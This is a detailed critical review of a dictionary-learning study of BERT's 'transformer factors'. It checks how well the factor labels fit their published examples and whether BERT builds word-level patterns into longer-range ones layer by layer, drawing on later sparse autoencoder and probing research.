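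Transformer factors may be less vulnerable than the directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' test. A direction's value is how far the hidden state extends along it, so every sentence has a value and some must be the largest. A factor has a large coefficient only if it helps to rebuild the hidden state better than competing factors do, and its coefficient is zero on most tokens. Training also moves factors towards groups of hidden states that recur in the data. This makes it more likely that a factor's top examples belong to a real group, but the factor could still fit a different group in another body of text.

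Yun and colleagues found no readable meaning in the raw coordinates, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in 80% of the sets. The illusion may arise less often with hidden states of ordinary tokens than with whole-sentence vectors from the final layer. Or Yun and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, since they report neither a count nor blind annotation. Bolukbasi and colleagues left ordinary tokens and earlier layers to later work.

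The evidence is stronger for one factor. Yun and colleagues checked the factor for the verb "left" against every occurrence of the word in the Brown corpus, an older collection in which people had marked parts of speech. This check used a second body of text and included weak activations as well as strong ones, but it covered only one word.

### Reading below the top

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the missing comparison with random directions for a closely related method. They trained sparse autoencoders on two language models from the Pythia family. GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from sample text, and a language model then used the description to predict activations on other text, including randomly chosen passages. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted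 and actual activations. Learned directions scored well above both random directions and raw coordinates in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. If BERT behaves similarly, the names of late-layer factors most need checking.

They also plotted which tokens activate a direction at every strength. One learned direction responded mostly to apostrophes, and its weak activations were on similar punctuation. The raw coordinate that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different strengths, which a list of its top examples would not have shown.

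Later researchers have chosen examples from across the activation range. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a model writes each description from 40 examples, four from each tenth of the range. The test uses 50 other active examples, also spread over the range, and 50 inactive ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also samples 40 examples by quantile. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It also adds a harder test that overly broad descriptions should fail, using passages where a similar direction is active but the one being described isn't.

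Researchers who sample the whole range of activations must still choose which texts to sample from. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still writes descriptions from the ten strongest sentences, but it draws these from four collections, and some features are active in only some of them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose 45 published examples mostly featured the English word "the". When the researchers put the whole vocabulary through short templates, the feature was activated by 22 tokens, none of which appeared in the published examples. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to words that express location.

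A description can also be tested on new text written to match it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated passages that should activate a feature and counted how often they did. Eight features had descriptions that scored above 0.9 on the usual test, yet none of the new passages activated them. For three of the eight, the cause may be that the generated passages began immediately with the text meant to activate the feature. Yun and colleagues had tried a small version of this check by hand in 2021, when they wrote new sentences for the adjective factor and measured whether its activation followed the pattern they had named.

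## What do transformer factors respond to, from single words to long passages?

Yun and colleagues sort transformer factors into three levels. Low-level factors each respond to one meaning of a word, and their importance scores peak in the early layers. Mid-level factors respond to patterns within a phrase or sentence, and high-level factors respond to patterns that run through a longer passage. The scores for both of these levels peak in the late layers. Yun and colleagues base this scheme on 26 named factors out of at least 532, and they don't say how many of the rest fit it. For most of the 26, they print enough examples to check the name, and some names fit the examples much better than others.

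### Single words

Factor 30, the factor for the verb "left", has the most evidence behind it. At layer 0, its five strongest examples all contain the word, but in unrelated uses: "left his family", "left broke", "left wing", "left hand" and "left halfback". At layer 2 the five are "what was left of this tropical depression", "left america", "left china", "left to starve" and the nickname "Lefty". At layer 4 all five describe a departure, by a mob, some federal troops, a member of a pride, a landowner's employees and a soul. (One label in the figure assigns these last five to layer 6, but they also head the layer-4 list in the appendix.)

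"Left, used as a verb" describes the factor for "left" better than "leaving, exiting", the sense that Yun and colleagues give it. They conclude that BERT has fully disambiguated the word by layer 4, and that the top 1,000 examples there all have this sense. But the 15 examples they list at that layer include "left everything to his son", "left unfinished" and "left thousands unemployed", none of which describes a departure. "Left" is a verb in all 15, as it is in two of the five top examples at layer 0 and four of the five at layer 2.

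The Brown corpus is well suited to testing that description because its annotators marked parts of speech, not senses. Yun and colleagues compared the factor's average activation on "left" as a verb with its average on other uses of the word. The averages are the same at layer 0, differ at layer 2 and differ more at layer 4, where a single cut-off almost separates the verb from the other uses.

Layer 0 appears to be BERT's input, which contains no information from the surrounding words, so the equality between verb and adjective there is unsurprising. It is still a useful baseline, because any separation at layer 2 or layer 4 must come from context.

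They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the layer-4 activation alone whether "left" is a verb. With only one input, this amounts to choosing a threshold. They compared it with two part-of-speech taggers, one of them a BERT model that someone had trained further for tagging:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on factor 30 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
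| Fine-tuned BERT tagger | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

Precision is the share of predicted verbs that really are verbs, recall is the share of real verbs that the method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Yun and colleagues find it "fascinating" that one factor does better than two classifiers trained on labelled data, but its lead over the BERT tagger is tiny. They don't give the number of occurrences, but the Brown corpus has about a million words, so there are probably a few hundred. With 300 verbs, the regression would make about 21 mistakes, the BERT tagger 22 and the perceptron tagger 36.

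The regression also learned from labels, and Yun and colleagues fitted it to the most useful ones, the Brown corpus annotations of this one word. A general tagger has to choose among all the parts of speech for every word, and any slight difference between the conventions of its training text and those of the Brown corpus would also lower its accuracy. Yun and colleagues do not mention held-out occurrences, although a method with one threshold to set has little room to overfit.

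F1 scores also depend on how often "left" is a verb. If 60% of the occurrences were verbs, a program that called every "left" a verb would score 75%, so the 96.5% should be judged against a baseline like that. Yun and colleagues don't report the same regression on the best of the 768 raw coordinates, which would be another helpful comparison.

The main result still holds. The dictionary was learned without grammatical labels, yet it contains a direction whose coefficient nearly separates the verb "left" from its other uses in text from a different source. But the test can't show that the factor separates senses, because it only compares verbs with non-verbs. It groups "left the body" with "left everything to his son" as verbs, and "left hand" with "left wing" as non-verbs.

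For each of the other low-level factors, the only evidence is a list of 15 examples at layer 4. Factor 2, for the noun "mind", has the most consistent list. Fourteen of the passages contain "mind" as a noun, and none contains the verb, as in "never mind". The fifteenth has "a memory in your head" instead, which suggests that the factor responds somewhat to the concept as well as the word.

Factor 47 is labelled "plants", in the sense of vegetation. Ten of its 15 passages mention trees, and only the other five depend on the word "plant" or "plants". None uses "plant" to mean a factory. The label seems right, but the factor covers a family of related words, so "one meaning of one word" is too narrow a description of what the early-peaking factors capture.

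The main text of the paper describes factor 16 as "park" used as "a common first and last name", and the appendix describes it as "park" used as a name of any kind. The main-text label fits only six of the 15 examples, which are about people called Park and all seem to concern the same murder case. The appendix label also fits another seven, which name other things, including the band Linkin Park, the television show South Park and a football ground. In the remaining two, "theme park guests" and "one of the park's legendary caves", "park" is an ordinary noun.

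The label for factor 33, the noun "light" in the sense of the natural agent that makes things visible, fits its examples least well. Some do match, such as "fading light" and "laser light". But seven of the 15 have little or nothing to do with visible light: two depict characters "in a sympathetic light", one shows someone in "an unflattering light", two concern a company called Early Light, one mentions a "light-brown" Volkswagen, and one mentions a "light-industrial" building. Two more are hard to classify. One mentions "red-light districts", and the other is about soldiers called light horsemen but also mentions moonlight.

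In the published version of their paper, Yun and colleagues call the Volkswagen example "a rare exception" and refer readers to the appendix for a fuller list, but such exceptions aren't rare in that list. A better label would be "light, used as a noun", which fits at least 12 of the 15 examples, including those about sympathetic and unflattering light. As with "left", the factor separates parts of speech more reliably than it separates senses.

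A test of whether a factor distinguishes word senses would need words whose meanings share a part of speech. The usual measures of a sparse autoencoder, reconstruction error and sparsity, don't show whether it can separate a word's meanings, so Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests around ambiguous words in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They found that autoencoders with a better trade-off between the two measures were not necessarily better at isolating single meanings.

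### Patterns within a sentence

For ten mid-level factors, Yun and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the strongest activation at each of four layers and counted how many appeared in a context that fitted the factor's label:

| Factor | Label | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | unit conversion in brackets, as in "160 mm" after a figure in inches | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
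| 42 | something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | doing or making something again | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 86 | consecutive years that name a football season | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| 102 | African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | paraphrase of a named person with a stated career | 15.5% | 99% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 184 | institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
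| 193 | time span in years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 195 | list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 225 | places in the United States, as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |

They interpret the table as showing that most of these patterns start to develop at layer 4 or 6. Eight of the ten are already above 90% by layer 6, and three are at 94% or more by layer 4, where the word-level examples come from. The importance scores of mid-level factors typically peak after layer 6. If the scores for these ten do too, a late peak often means that an established pattern activates the factor more strongly, not that the pattern has just appeared.

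The three early factors respond to misfortunes, African names and time spans. A single word such as "died" or "typhus" can signal a misfortune, "Muzorewa" is an African name in any sentence, and two numbers and a dash are enough for a time span. The only obvious reason to class these factors as sentence-level rather than word-level, like "plants", is that their importance scores peak later.

The two slowest rows, unit conversions and abbreviations, both require relating one part of a sentence to another. Recognising the abbreviation in "the world wide fund for nature (wwf)" means relating what is inside the brackets to what comes before them, and recognising a unit conversion means relating 140 cm to the length in inches that it restates. These rows are the best evidence in the table that some factors respond to such relations and that the relations take more layers to form, though two rows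 out of ten are weak support.

A factor can score zero in the table and still be active and follow a pattern. At layers 4 and 6, the top examples of factor 13 contain many other things in brackets: the issue number of a history journal, the number of times a team finished second, an actor's name after a role. Yun and colleagues say that brackets and numbers trigger the factor at those layers. With the label "something in brackets after the thing it belongs to", the early scores would be much higher.

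The choice of label therefore affects the apparent trend. Yun and colleagues seem to have summarised each pattern from examples at layer 8 and applied that summary at all four layers. This favours the later layers, because a factor's pattern at layer 8 will tend to score well there, while a different but equally consistent pattern at layer 4 will count as a failure. It would be fairer to label each layer's examples separately and then check whether the labels agree.

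The layer-8 scores have a further problem, because the label was tested partly on the same examples that suggested it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by using separate sets of articles for writing a description and for testing it, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.

Not every row rises steadily. The football seasons rise from 0% to 100% and then fall to 85%, and the "city, state" pattern falls at layer 10. A few misjudged examples can't explain the drop from 100% to 85%, because each example counts for half a percentage point and the drop is therefore 30 examples. The factor's strongest contexts must have changed between the layers.

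Some labels are also much easier to satisfy than others. The layer-10 examples of "something unfortunate" include a broken foot, a goalkeeper with the flu, a theft from a playwright, a cholera programme, and crime in a London street. Many random Wikipedia passages would contain something unfortunate, but very few would contain a unit conversion. The figures of 94% for one factor and 95.5% for another aren't comparable without the share of random passages that fit each label.

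Overlapping snippets affect these percentages too. Yun and colleagues print 15 snippets for African names at layer 10. Six of them mention the same person, Mwanga, and appear to come from one article about a jazz album. Those six include two pairs of nearly identical snippets. Others among the 15 repeat a passage about Bishop Muzorewa and one about Nnamdi Azikiwe. If the full 200 snippets overlap this much, a score of 100% is based on far fewer than 200 independent examples.

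The table also leaves out weaker activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) gives examples for a feature from a related kind of sparse model. The feature's top activations all occur in a coding context, but its lower activations come from diverse contexts. The label "computer code" would have received a perfect score if only the top 200 activations were counted.

The appendix adds several mid-level factors without scores. Three of them respond to grammatical patterns that linguists could have predicted. Factor 51 responds to the possessive "'s", and factor 25 mostly to relative clauses such as "which seats 19". Factor 134, labelled "transition sentence", responds to the join between two clauses, which is nearly always "but", "and" or a semicolon. All three labels fit their examples well.

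Factor 152 is labelled "in some locations", but the label looks wrong. Nine of the 15 passages do give a location for something, such as the headquarters of Somalia's central bank in Mogadishu. The other six include actinides that "also exhibit similar behaviour", two Russian works that "both feature" scenes of wolf hunting, and models who "have each worn" a certain garment twice. Like most of the location examples, these sentences give another instance of something the article has been discussing, often with "also", "both", "each" or "for instance". If that is the real pattern, the factor is more abstract than its label suggests, and someone who read only the first few examples could easily miss the pattern.

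### Edited sentences for the adjective factor

For factor 35, Yun and colleagues went beyond reading top examples. They took a sentence on which the factor is highly active, from a review that describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They then changed the adjectives and measured the activation again on one marked word at layer 8. Their label for the factor is "consecutive adjectives". The last two columns below count the adjectives that remain and those that pass judgement on the work, a count that involves some discretion:

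| Sentence | Activation | Adjectives | Evaluative adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other positive adjectives ("delightful, lively") | 9.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative adjectives ("annoying, boring") | 8.2 | 5 | 5 |
| New sentence that praises a book | 7.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 | 5 | 1 |
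| Three adjectives replaced by the unknown-word token | 5.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated sentence about balloons in a game | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the activation is higher the closer a sentence comes to the pattern in their label. The neutral adjectives are a problem for this conclusion. They form a run as long as the original's, if "rock" counts as an adjective, yet they lower the activation more than removing three adjectives does. That removal leaves only "thrilling and sometimes downright silly", which is hardly a run, and the activation is still 7.8.

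Both results make sense if the factor responds to evaluative language of the kind critics use in reviews. The shortened sentence still describes the songs as thrilling and silly, while the neutral version mostly describes how they sound. The negative version keeps a high activation because negative reviews also use evaluative language. The evaluative counts put the sentences in the same order as the activations, except for the sentence with unknown-word tokens, which may themselves lower the activation.

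The factor's top examples support the same conclusion. Nearly all those Yun and colleagues print at layers 4, 6 and 8 judge a film, an album, a show or a performer. One says that an OutKast album "reeks of artful ambition rendered with impeccable skill", which is plainly evaluative but has no consecutive adjectives.

Still, the factor may respond most to strings of adjectives within a review, with both the string and the judgement raising its activation. The test contains no sentence that would separate the two, because the new sentence about a book is a review with three adjectives in a row and the balloon sentence has neither feature. A run of neutral adjectives in another kind of text could separate them, such as "the soil is dry, sandy, shallow and grey", which should produce a high activation if the label is right. So could a review with strong opinions and few adjectives, such as "critics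 loathed the album and audiences walked out".

Each condition is also a single sentence. Replacing one set of positive adjectives with another lowered the activation by 0.3, so some of the other differences may be due as much to the particular words as to the intended change. For instance, "heartbroken" is an odd word for songs, which might account for part of the drop in the negative version. Testing 50 sentences per condition could show whether the difference between 7.8 and 6.2 is real.

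In the first version of the paper, Yun and colleagues describe the balloon sentence as a random sentence with a quotation mark; later they call it simply a random sentence. A quotation mark would have tested whether the quotation marks around the review explained the activation, but the printed sentence has none. Since the original, its variants and the new sentence all quote a judgement, quotation may still contribute to the activation.

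### Repetition, biographies and topics

Because the importance curves of mid-level and high-level factors look alike, Yun and colleagues separated the two groups by hand, using LIME. They put a factor in the high-level group if its pattern seemed to span a long stretch of text. High-level factors therefore have long patterns by definition, and the importance scores don't show that longer patterns form later than shorter ones. To help tell the two groups apart, the blogger credwood suggests training a separate dictionary on the vectors inside each layer, right after self-attention.

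The printed "long" passages are only about a hundred words or fewer. Yun and colleagues name four high-level factors and show examples of each at layer 10.

Factor 297 is the "repetitive pattern detector". In one of its two main examples, the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice, about 40 words apart. In the other, an airline's lounge rules repeat a phrase about class and Star Alliance three times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects two or more nearly identical vectors "without caring what they are", and consider this much more abstract than the mid-level patterns.

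The 20 passages in the appendix have no subject in common. Their topics include drama CDs, a series of singing books, fighter aircraft, a typhoon, comics and a Polish literary prize. But about 12 of the passages repeat a phrase, a title or a whole template. In the singing-book passage, for example, the entries for books one to four are identical apart from the number and the year.

The other passages are weaker. About seven are weak because they mainly repeat a name or designation, such as the character Krivenko, the island Chichi-jima or a type of jet engine, and almost any article repeats the name of its subject. One passage only lists an aircraft's fuel and speed figures, repeating the units but not the numbers.

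The names, song titles and templates may all fit the description "a sequence of tokens that has occurred before". BERT receives "Krivenko" as several word pieces, for example, and each mention repeats the whole sequence. This description could easily be tested by copying a phrase into an ordinary passage, measuring the activation, and then measuring it again with one copy replaced by a paraphrase.

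Many of the repetitions are also close together. The names of the drama CDs recur every few words, so detecting them requires no more context than detecting a unit conversion. The song title is a better example of a long-range pattern.

Factor 322 responds to the opening of a biography. In the LIME map of its main examples, the words for a person's name, age, career and family all have high weights. Yun and colleagues regard these as mid-level information that BERT combines into a high-level pattern. The map is consistent with this interpretation, but LIME gives each word a separate weight, so it can't show whether the parts matter in combination.

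The appendix prints 21 passages for this factor. Nineteen report a birth or give a person's dates at the start of an article. The other two, about the marriages of a man named Flournoy and the American president Franklin Pierce, don't fit the label "someone born in some year". But all 21 passages contain a Wikipedia heading, such as "early life", "marriage and children" or the title of a new article, with personal details soon after it. The factor might respond to the start of a section about someone's life, including the heading.

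A different body of text could settle this, such as a novel that mentions in passing that a woman was born in Leeds in 1920, the daughter of a miner. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, one coordinate's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, but its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the problem isn't limited to the final layer.

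The last two high-level factors respond to topics. Factor 386, labeled "war", has examples about battles, warships, medals, military schools and General Patton slapping a soldier. The label fits if it covers military matters in general. Factor 170 is labeled "music production", but its passages are mostly about music videos, concerts, chart positions and promotional tours. Only a handful describe the making of a recording, so "pop music" would be a more accurate label.

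Yun and colleagues present all four under the heading of long-range dependency, which normally means that one word's role depends on another word some distance away. Repetition fits this definition, since the second copy of a phrase is a repetition only because of the first. A topic can be recognised without any such dependency, because words like "battalion", "regiment" and "commander" each point to war on their own. A program that counted such words and ignored their order could recognise most of the passages for factor 386.

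## Does BERT build from words to long-range patterns layer by layer?

BERT's early layers mainly carry information about the word itself, and later layers progressively add information about its context. Studies that used no learned dictionary support this. Within a sentence, relations between distant words also tend to need more layers than relations between close ones. But there is only weak evidence for two further conclusions by Yun and colleagues, that early patterns persist to the last layer and that BERT combines them into later ones.

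### Curves, labels and inferences

Yun and colleagues infer from the smoothness of the importance curves that a strong early feature continues to the end "with gradually decayed weight", because many other features join it on the way. They think abstract information develops slowly from the early layers. In their account of the biography factor, they add that BERT combines earlier patterns into later ones. They compare this progression to the one in image networks, where early layers respond to simple features and later layers to abstract ones.

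"Transformer visualization via dictionary learning" shows only that the importance scores of some factors peak in early layers and those of others in late ones. Its appendix plots the curves of 16 low-level and 16 mid-level factors. The two sets have clearly different shapes, but they are chosen examples. Counting peak layers over the whole dictionary would show whether factors fall into two groups or are spread evenly between the extremes.

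Sentence-level and long-range factors were separated by hand, so the curves support at most two stages. It is also an inference that a pattern persists on a given token, or that early patterns combine into late ones, because a smooth curve doesn't establish either.

### How much BERT's structure would produce by itself

Suppose a token's hidden state has length 10 and consists of a single pattern, so the pattern's coefficient is 10. The next layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. The sum has length √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. Normalisation shrinks it back to 10, which multiplies everything in it by 0.894. If every layer does the same, the coefficient falls to 8.9 after one layer, 5.1 after six and 3.3 after ten, even though no layer has removed the pattern or responded to it.

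The example omits the sparsity penalty and the scales that BERT learns for each coordinate, but it shows that a pattern present in the input, such as the token's identity, declines slowly and smoothly by default if later layers don't change it. Patterns that depend on context are absent from the input vector, so they can only grow from there. Almost any network built like BERT would therefore show some division into early and late factors, as long as it used context.

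BERT's self-attention connects every token to every other token from the first layer, so a phrase 40 words away is as directly accessible at layer 1 as the neighbouring word. The architecture therefore doesn't explain why certain factors peak at layer 8 or 10 and not at layer 2. In a typical image network, by contrast, each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture, and the patch widens from layer to layer, so large patterns have to come late. If long-range patterns also come late in BERT, the cause is training, and only measurements on the trained network can establish whether they do.

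The control with single coordinates, whose curves had no clear shape, answers this less well than it seems to. A coordinate mixes contributions from many patterns, some fading and some growing, so its curve could be shapeless even if every pattern in it rose or fell smoothly. The control does give the dictionary some support, because seeing the smooth decline requires a direction that separates one pattern from the rest, and the learned factors apparently do this better than the coordinates.

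Differences in vector length between layers could also move the peaks, but Yun and colleagues do not report lengths by layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) measured them in GPT-style models and found that the average length increases through the layers. But those models don't normalise the running sum between layers, so contributions accumulate. BERT's normalisation gives every vector of 768 numbers the same length, about 27.7, then applies learned scales and offsets. Lengths can differ between BERT's layers only through those scales and offsets, so growth on the same scale is unlikely. Someone with a copy of BERT could check this in minutes.

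### The word's share of the hidden state

The decline in the example should make a word's hidden states in different sentences less similar from layer to layer, which researchers can measure without a dictionary. If two sentences contain "left" and the updates from their contexts have nothing in common, the similarity between the two hidden states comes entirely from the shared word, and their cosine equals the word's share of the squared length. In the example this share is 80% after one layer, 26% after six and 11% after ten. Real contexts overlap, so the similarity should fall more gradually.

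The lower similarity that Ethayarajh found in BERT's upper layers fits this prediction. He used sentences from a series of public sentence-similarity tests and kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts. He measured similarity as the average cosine over all pairs of a word's occurrences, minus the average cosine between random words. The language models ELMo and GPT-2 showed the same trend, although ELMo isn't a transformer.

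This is good evidence for the first stage of the ordering, since it involves neither learned directions nor hand-written labels. It doesn't show whether the information that replaces the word concerns the neighbouring word, the whole passage or the token's position.

A second measurement bears on the passage-level factors, such as those for war or pop music. In BERT, words from the same sentence became less alike in the later layers, except at layer 12, though they always remained more similar than random words. Ethayarajh took this to mean that BERT uses the sentence to inform a word's meaning without treating all its words as similar. If a topic took up much of every token's hidden state in a passage, words from the same sentence should have become more alike. Topic factors could still exist, but they probably account for a modest part of each hidden state.

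The fall in similarity may also reverse near the end of the network. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, applied the same kind of average to 836 English words, half with a single sense and half with several, using ten sentences from SemCor for each set of occurrences. Similarity decreased through most of BERT but peaked at layer 11. They attribute the peak to BERT's training task, in which the last layers have to output a token and so recover information about the input token that the middle layers had diluted. Voita and colleagues had already described the same two phases, in which a network first encodes context and then reconstructs the token.

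If they are right, the weight of early factors doesn't keep falling through the last layer. Yun and colleagues' printed examples stop at layer 10, just before the possible rebound. But part of the peak may come from how similarity was measured. Garí Soler and Apidianaki plot raw cosine similarities without subtracting the similarity between random words, and Ethayarajh found that random words are much more alike in BERT's second-to-last layer (layer 11 in a 12-layer model) than in its last.

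The same experiment also shows that word-level information extends beyond the early layers. At every layer, words with one sense had more similar hidden states than ambiguous words did. This held even when all ten sentences for an ambiguous word used the same sense, so BERT's vectors seem to reflect how much a word's use varied in the training text as well as its meaning in the given sentence.

### The order of linguistic tasks

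The best-known evidence for an ordering comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), published two years before the transformer factors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick tested whether BERT's layers follow the order of steps in older language software, which first labelled parts of speech, then analysed grammar, then worked out who did what to whom. They trained probing classifiers for eight tasks. Each classifier received only the vectors of one or two marked words or phrases, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

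For each task they trained a series of classifiers. One could use only the input vectors, the next could also use layer 1, the next layers 1 and 2, and so on. If Δ(l) is the gain in score from adding layer l, the expected layer of a task is

(1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L))

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much the score rises at each layer. If a score rises by 20 points at layer 1, by 5 at layer 2 and by another 5 at layer 8, the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 40)/30, or about 2.3. A second measure also averages the layer numbers, but uses the weights learned by a classifier with access to all the layers.

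Both measures gave broadly the same order, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions, such as "he" and "the hurt man", refer to the same person). Each task appeared at about the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. This suggests that training spreads the work over the available layers, rather than each task needing a fixed number of steps. If coreference needed eight steps, for example, it would be finished at layer 8 in both models.

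The order held on average, but many examples didn't need the later layers. In the 24-layer model, the largest gains were mostly in layers 1 to 7, and Tenney and colleagues suspect that the classifiers could predict many cases from shallow statistics. In one of their test sets, the input vectors alone were enough for 89% of the part-of-speech labels. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks was generally spread across the network. For two of those tasks, the learned weights were close to equal for all layers, so it makes little sense to say that BERT forms the relevant patterns at a particular depth.

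The expected layer also depends on the mix of easy and hard examples. In the calculation above, if the gain at layer 1 were 5 points instead of 20, the expected layer would rise from 2.3 to 3.7, although the hardest examples would still need layer 8. A task can therefore seem to depend on later layers because its test set contains few easy examples.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, 2021) showed how much context length matters. They repeated the analysis on the 12-layer model for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. For each example, they recorded the context length, which is the distance from the start of the first marked phrase to the end of the last one. They then recalculated the expected layers separately for short and long examples.

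For every range of context lengths, finding grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than recognising names of people, places and organisations. But dependencies would appear to come later if all those in the test set spanned nine or more tokens and all the names spanned three to five. Giving two tasks the same distribution of context lengths changed the gap between their expected layers by as much as 1.24 layers. Different choices of context length could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

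That number is less than 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, so the data still rule out most orders. Only some pairs of tasks keep their order whatever the lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the earlier results do not necessarily show that BERT carries out a sequence of steps from grammar to meaning.

Their results are more favourable to Yun and colleagues, who order patterns partly by length. For four of the seven tasks, including dependencies and coreference, the expected layer rose as the test set included longer contexts. This is direct evidence, with known labels and measured distances, that relations over a longer span tend to need more layers. It also fits the slow rise of the factors for unit conversions and abbreviations, which relate one part of a sentence to another.

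However, the distances were short. The longest category began at nine tokens, whereas the best example of a long-range factor was a song title repeated about 40 words later. None of the eight tasks resembles recognizing a biography or a topic. Longer examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as more complicated grammar. The remaining three tasks didn't show the same clear increase. The idea that BERT processes longer-range patterns in later layers is reasonable within a sentence but mostly untested over longer passages.

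### Does a pattern stay on the same token?

A factor's importance curve doesn't follow one group of tokens, so it could be smooth even if the factor were active for only two or three layers on any one token, as long as those layers varied from token to token. Finding out whether early patterns persist requires following individual tokens through the network.

Yun and colleagues did something like this once, when they compared "left" as a verb with its other uses by following the same occurrences of the word from layer to layer. But the results they discuss cover layers 0, 2 and 4, where the factor is still developing, so they don't show what happens to it later.

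credwood adapted the released code to GPT-style models but didn't have the computing power to train a dictionary, so that attempt produced no results. The closest later test is the work of Lawson and colleagues, who trained a single sparse autoencoder on hidden states from every layer of a model. Most of their models were from the Pythia family. Because of the skip connections, they expected a direction to switch on at some token and remain active in the layers above, much as Yun and colleagues had.

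They used a billion tokens of text and a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, or 32,768 directions for the smallest model. Each code kept only the 32 strongest directions. They also rescaled the vectors and chose an error measure that wouldn't favour layers with longer vectors, which removes one of the doubts about pooling BERT's layers.

The shared dictionary worked fairly well. It left 8% to 11% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained on the Pythia models, and more on two newer models, Gemma 2 2B (21%) and Llama 3.2 3B (30%). One list of directions can therefore approximate all the layers of some transformers well. Yun and colleagues assumed the same for BERT but reported no comparable figure.

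Lawson and colleagues did not get the result they expected from the test of persistence. For each direction and token, they divided the activation at each layer by the total across layers, which gives a distribution over layers. Its variance is zero when the direction is active at only one layer and grows as the activity spreads out. When they pooled 10 million tokens, a typical direction was spread widely across layers, with a variance between 54% and 88% of the variance for all directions together. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the direction's pooled variance.

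A result between 1% and 10% corresponds to a run of about one to three layers. In a 12-layer model, activity spread evenly over the layers has a total variance of about 11.9, so a direction with 70% of that has a pooled variance of 8.3. If the direction is equally active on two neighbouring layers for each token, its single-token variance is 0.25, or 3% of the pooled variance. For three layers the result is 8%, and for four it is 15%. If a direction followed the same gradual decline on every token, the pooled and single-token distributions would be identical and the result would be 100%.

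In these models, a direction can be active at many layers overall but for only a few layers at a time on each token. A smooth importance curve would be most misleading in this case.

The result should be tested on BERT before it is applied there. Pythia's hidden states grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so a pattern that stays the same size becomes a smaller part of each. Once 32 other directions are stronger, the code drops the pattern, even though it is still present in the hidden state. The sparse coding penalty used for BERT also removes weak patterns, but it doesn't fix the number of directions that can be active. With tens of thousands of directions available, training can also assign slightly different ones to the same pattern at different depths. The dictionary for BERT was probably much smaller, which would leave less room for such duplicates.

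Lawson and colleagues tested whether patterns persist across layers but change direction. Before encoding each hidden state, they applied a learned transformation that brings each layer's vectors closer in form to those of the final layer. If changes of direction were the main reason for the short runs, the runs should have become much longer. The single-token spread did increase, but the overall results were similar. Changes of direction explain some of the apparent switching in these models, and they could matter in BERT too, since its normalisation rescales each coordinate separately.

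A simple check for BERT itself would be to find the 1,000 tokens on which a word-level factor is strongest at layer 4, then record its coefficient on each of them at every later layer. A gradual decline on individual tokens would support persistence. If the coefficient instead dropped suddenly to zero on most tokens, at different layers for different tokens, that would mean the smooth curves came from averaging.

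### Do later patterns use earlier ones?

Persistence alone doesn't show that BERT builds late patterns out of early ones. Even if the biography factor is strongest in passages that contain a name and a date of birth, BERT may not have combined an earlier factor for names with one for dates. It could compute the late pattern from the words in another way.

The order can also be reversed, with the relation between words resolved before the type of a single word. Tenney and colleagues traced their classifiers' predictions through the layers of the 12-layer model for individual sentences, one of which began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The classifiers first labelled "Toronto" as a place. According to the layer ranges on a poster by the same group, they identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, but changed its label to an organisation, in this case a sports team,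 only in layers 3 to 7.

Another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", followed the expected order. The classifiers changed "today" from a common noun to part of a proper name in layers 3 to 5, and from a date to part of an organisation's name in layers 4 and 5. They began to treat "China Today" as the one doing the blacking out in layers 6 to 9. These two cases show that an order that holds on average needn't hold in every sentence, but they can't show how common either order is, because Tenney and colleagues selected ambiguous sentences.

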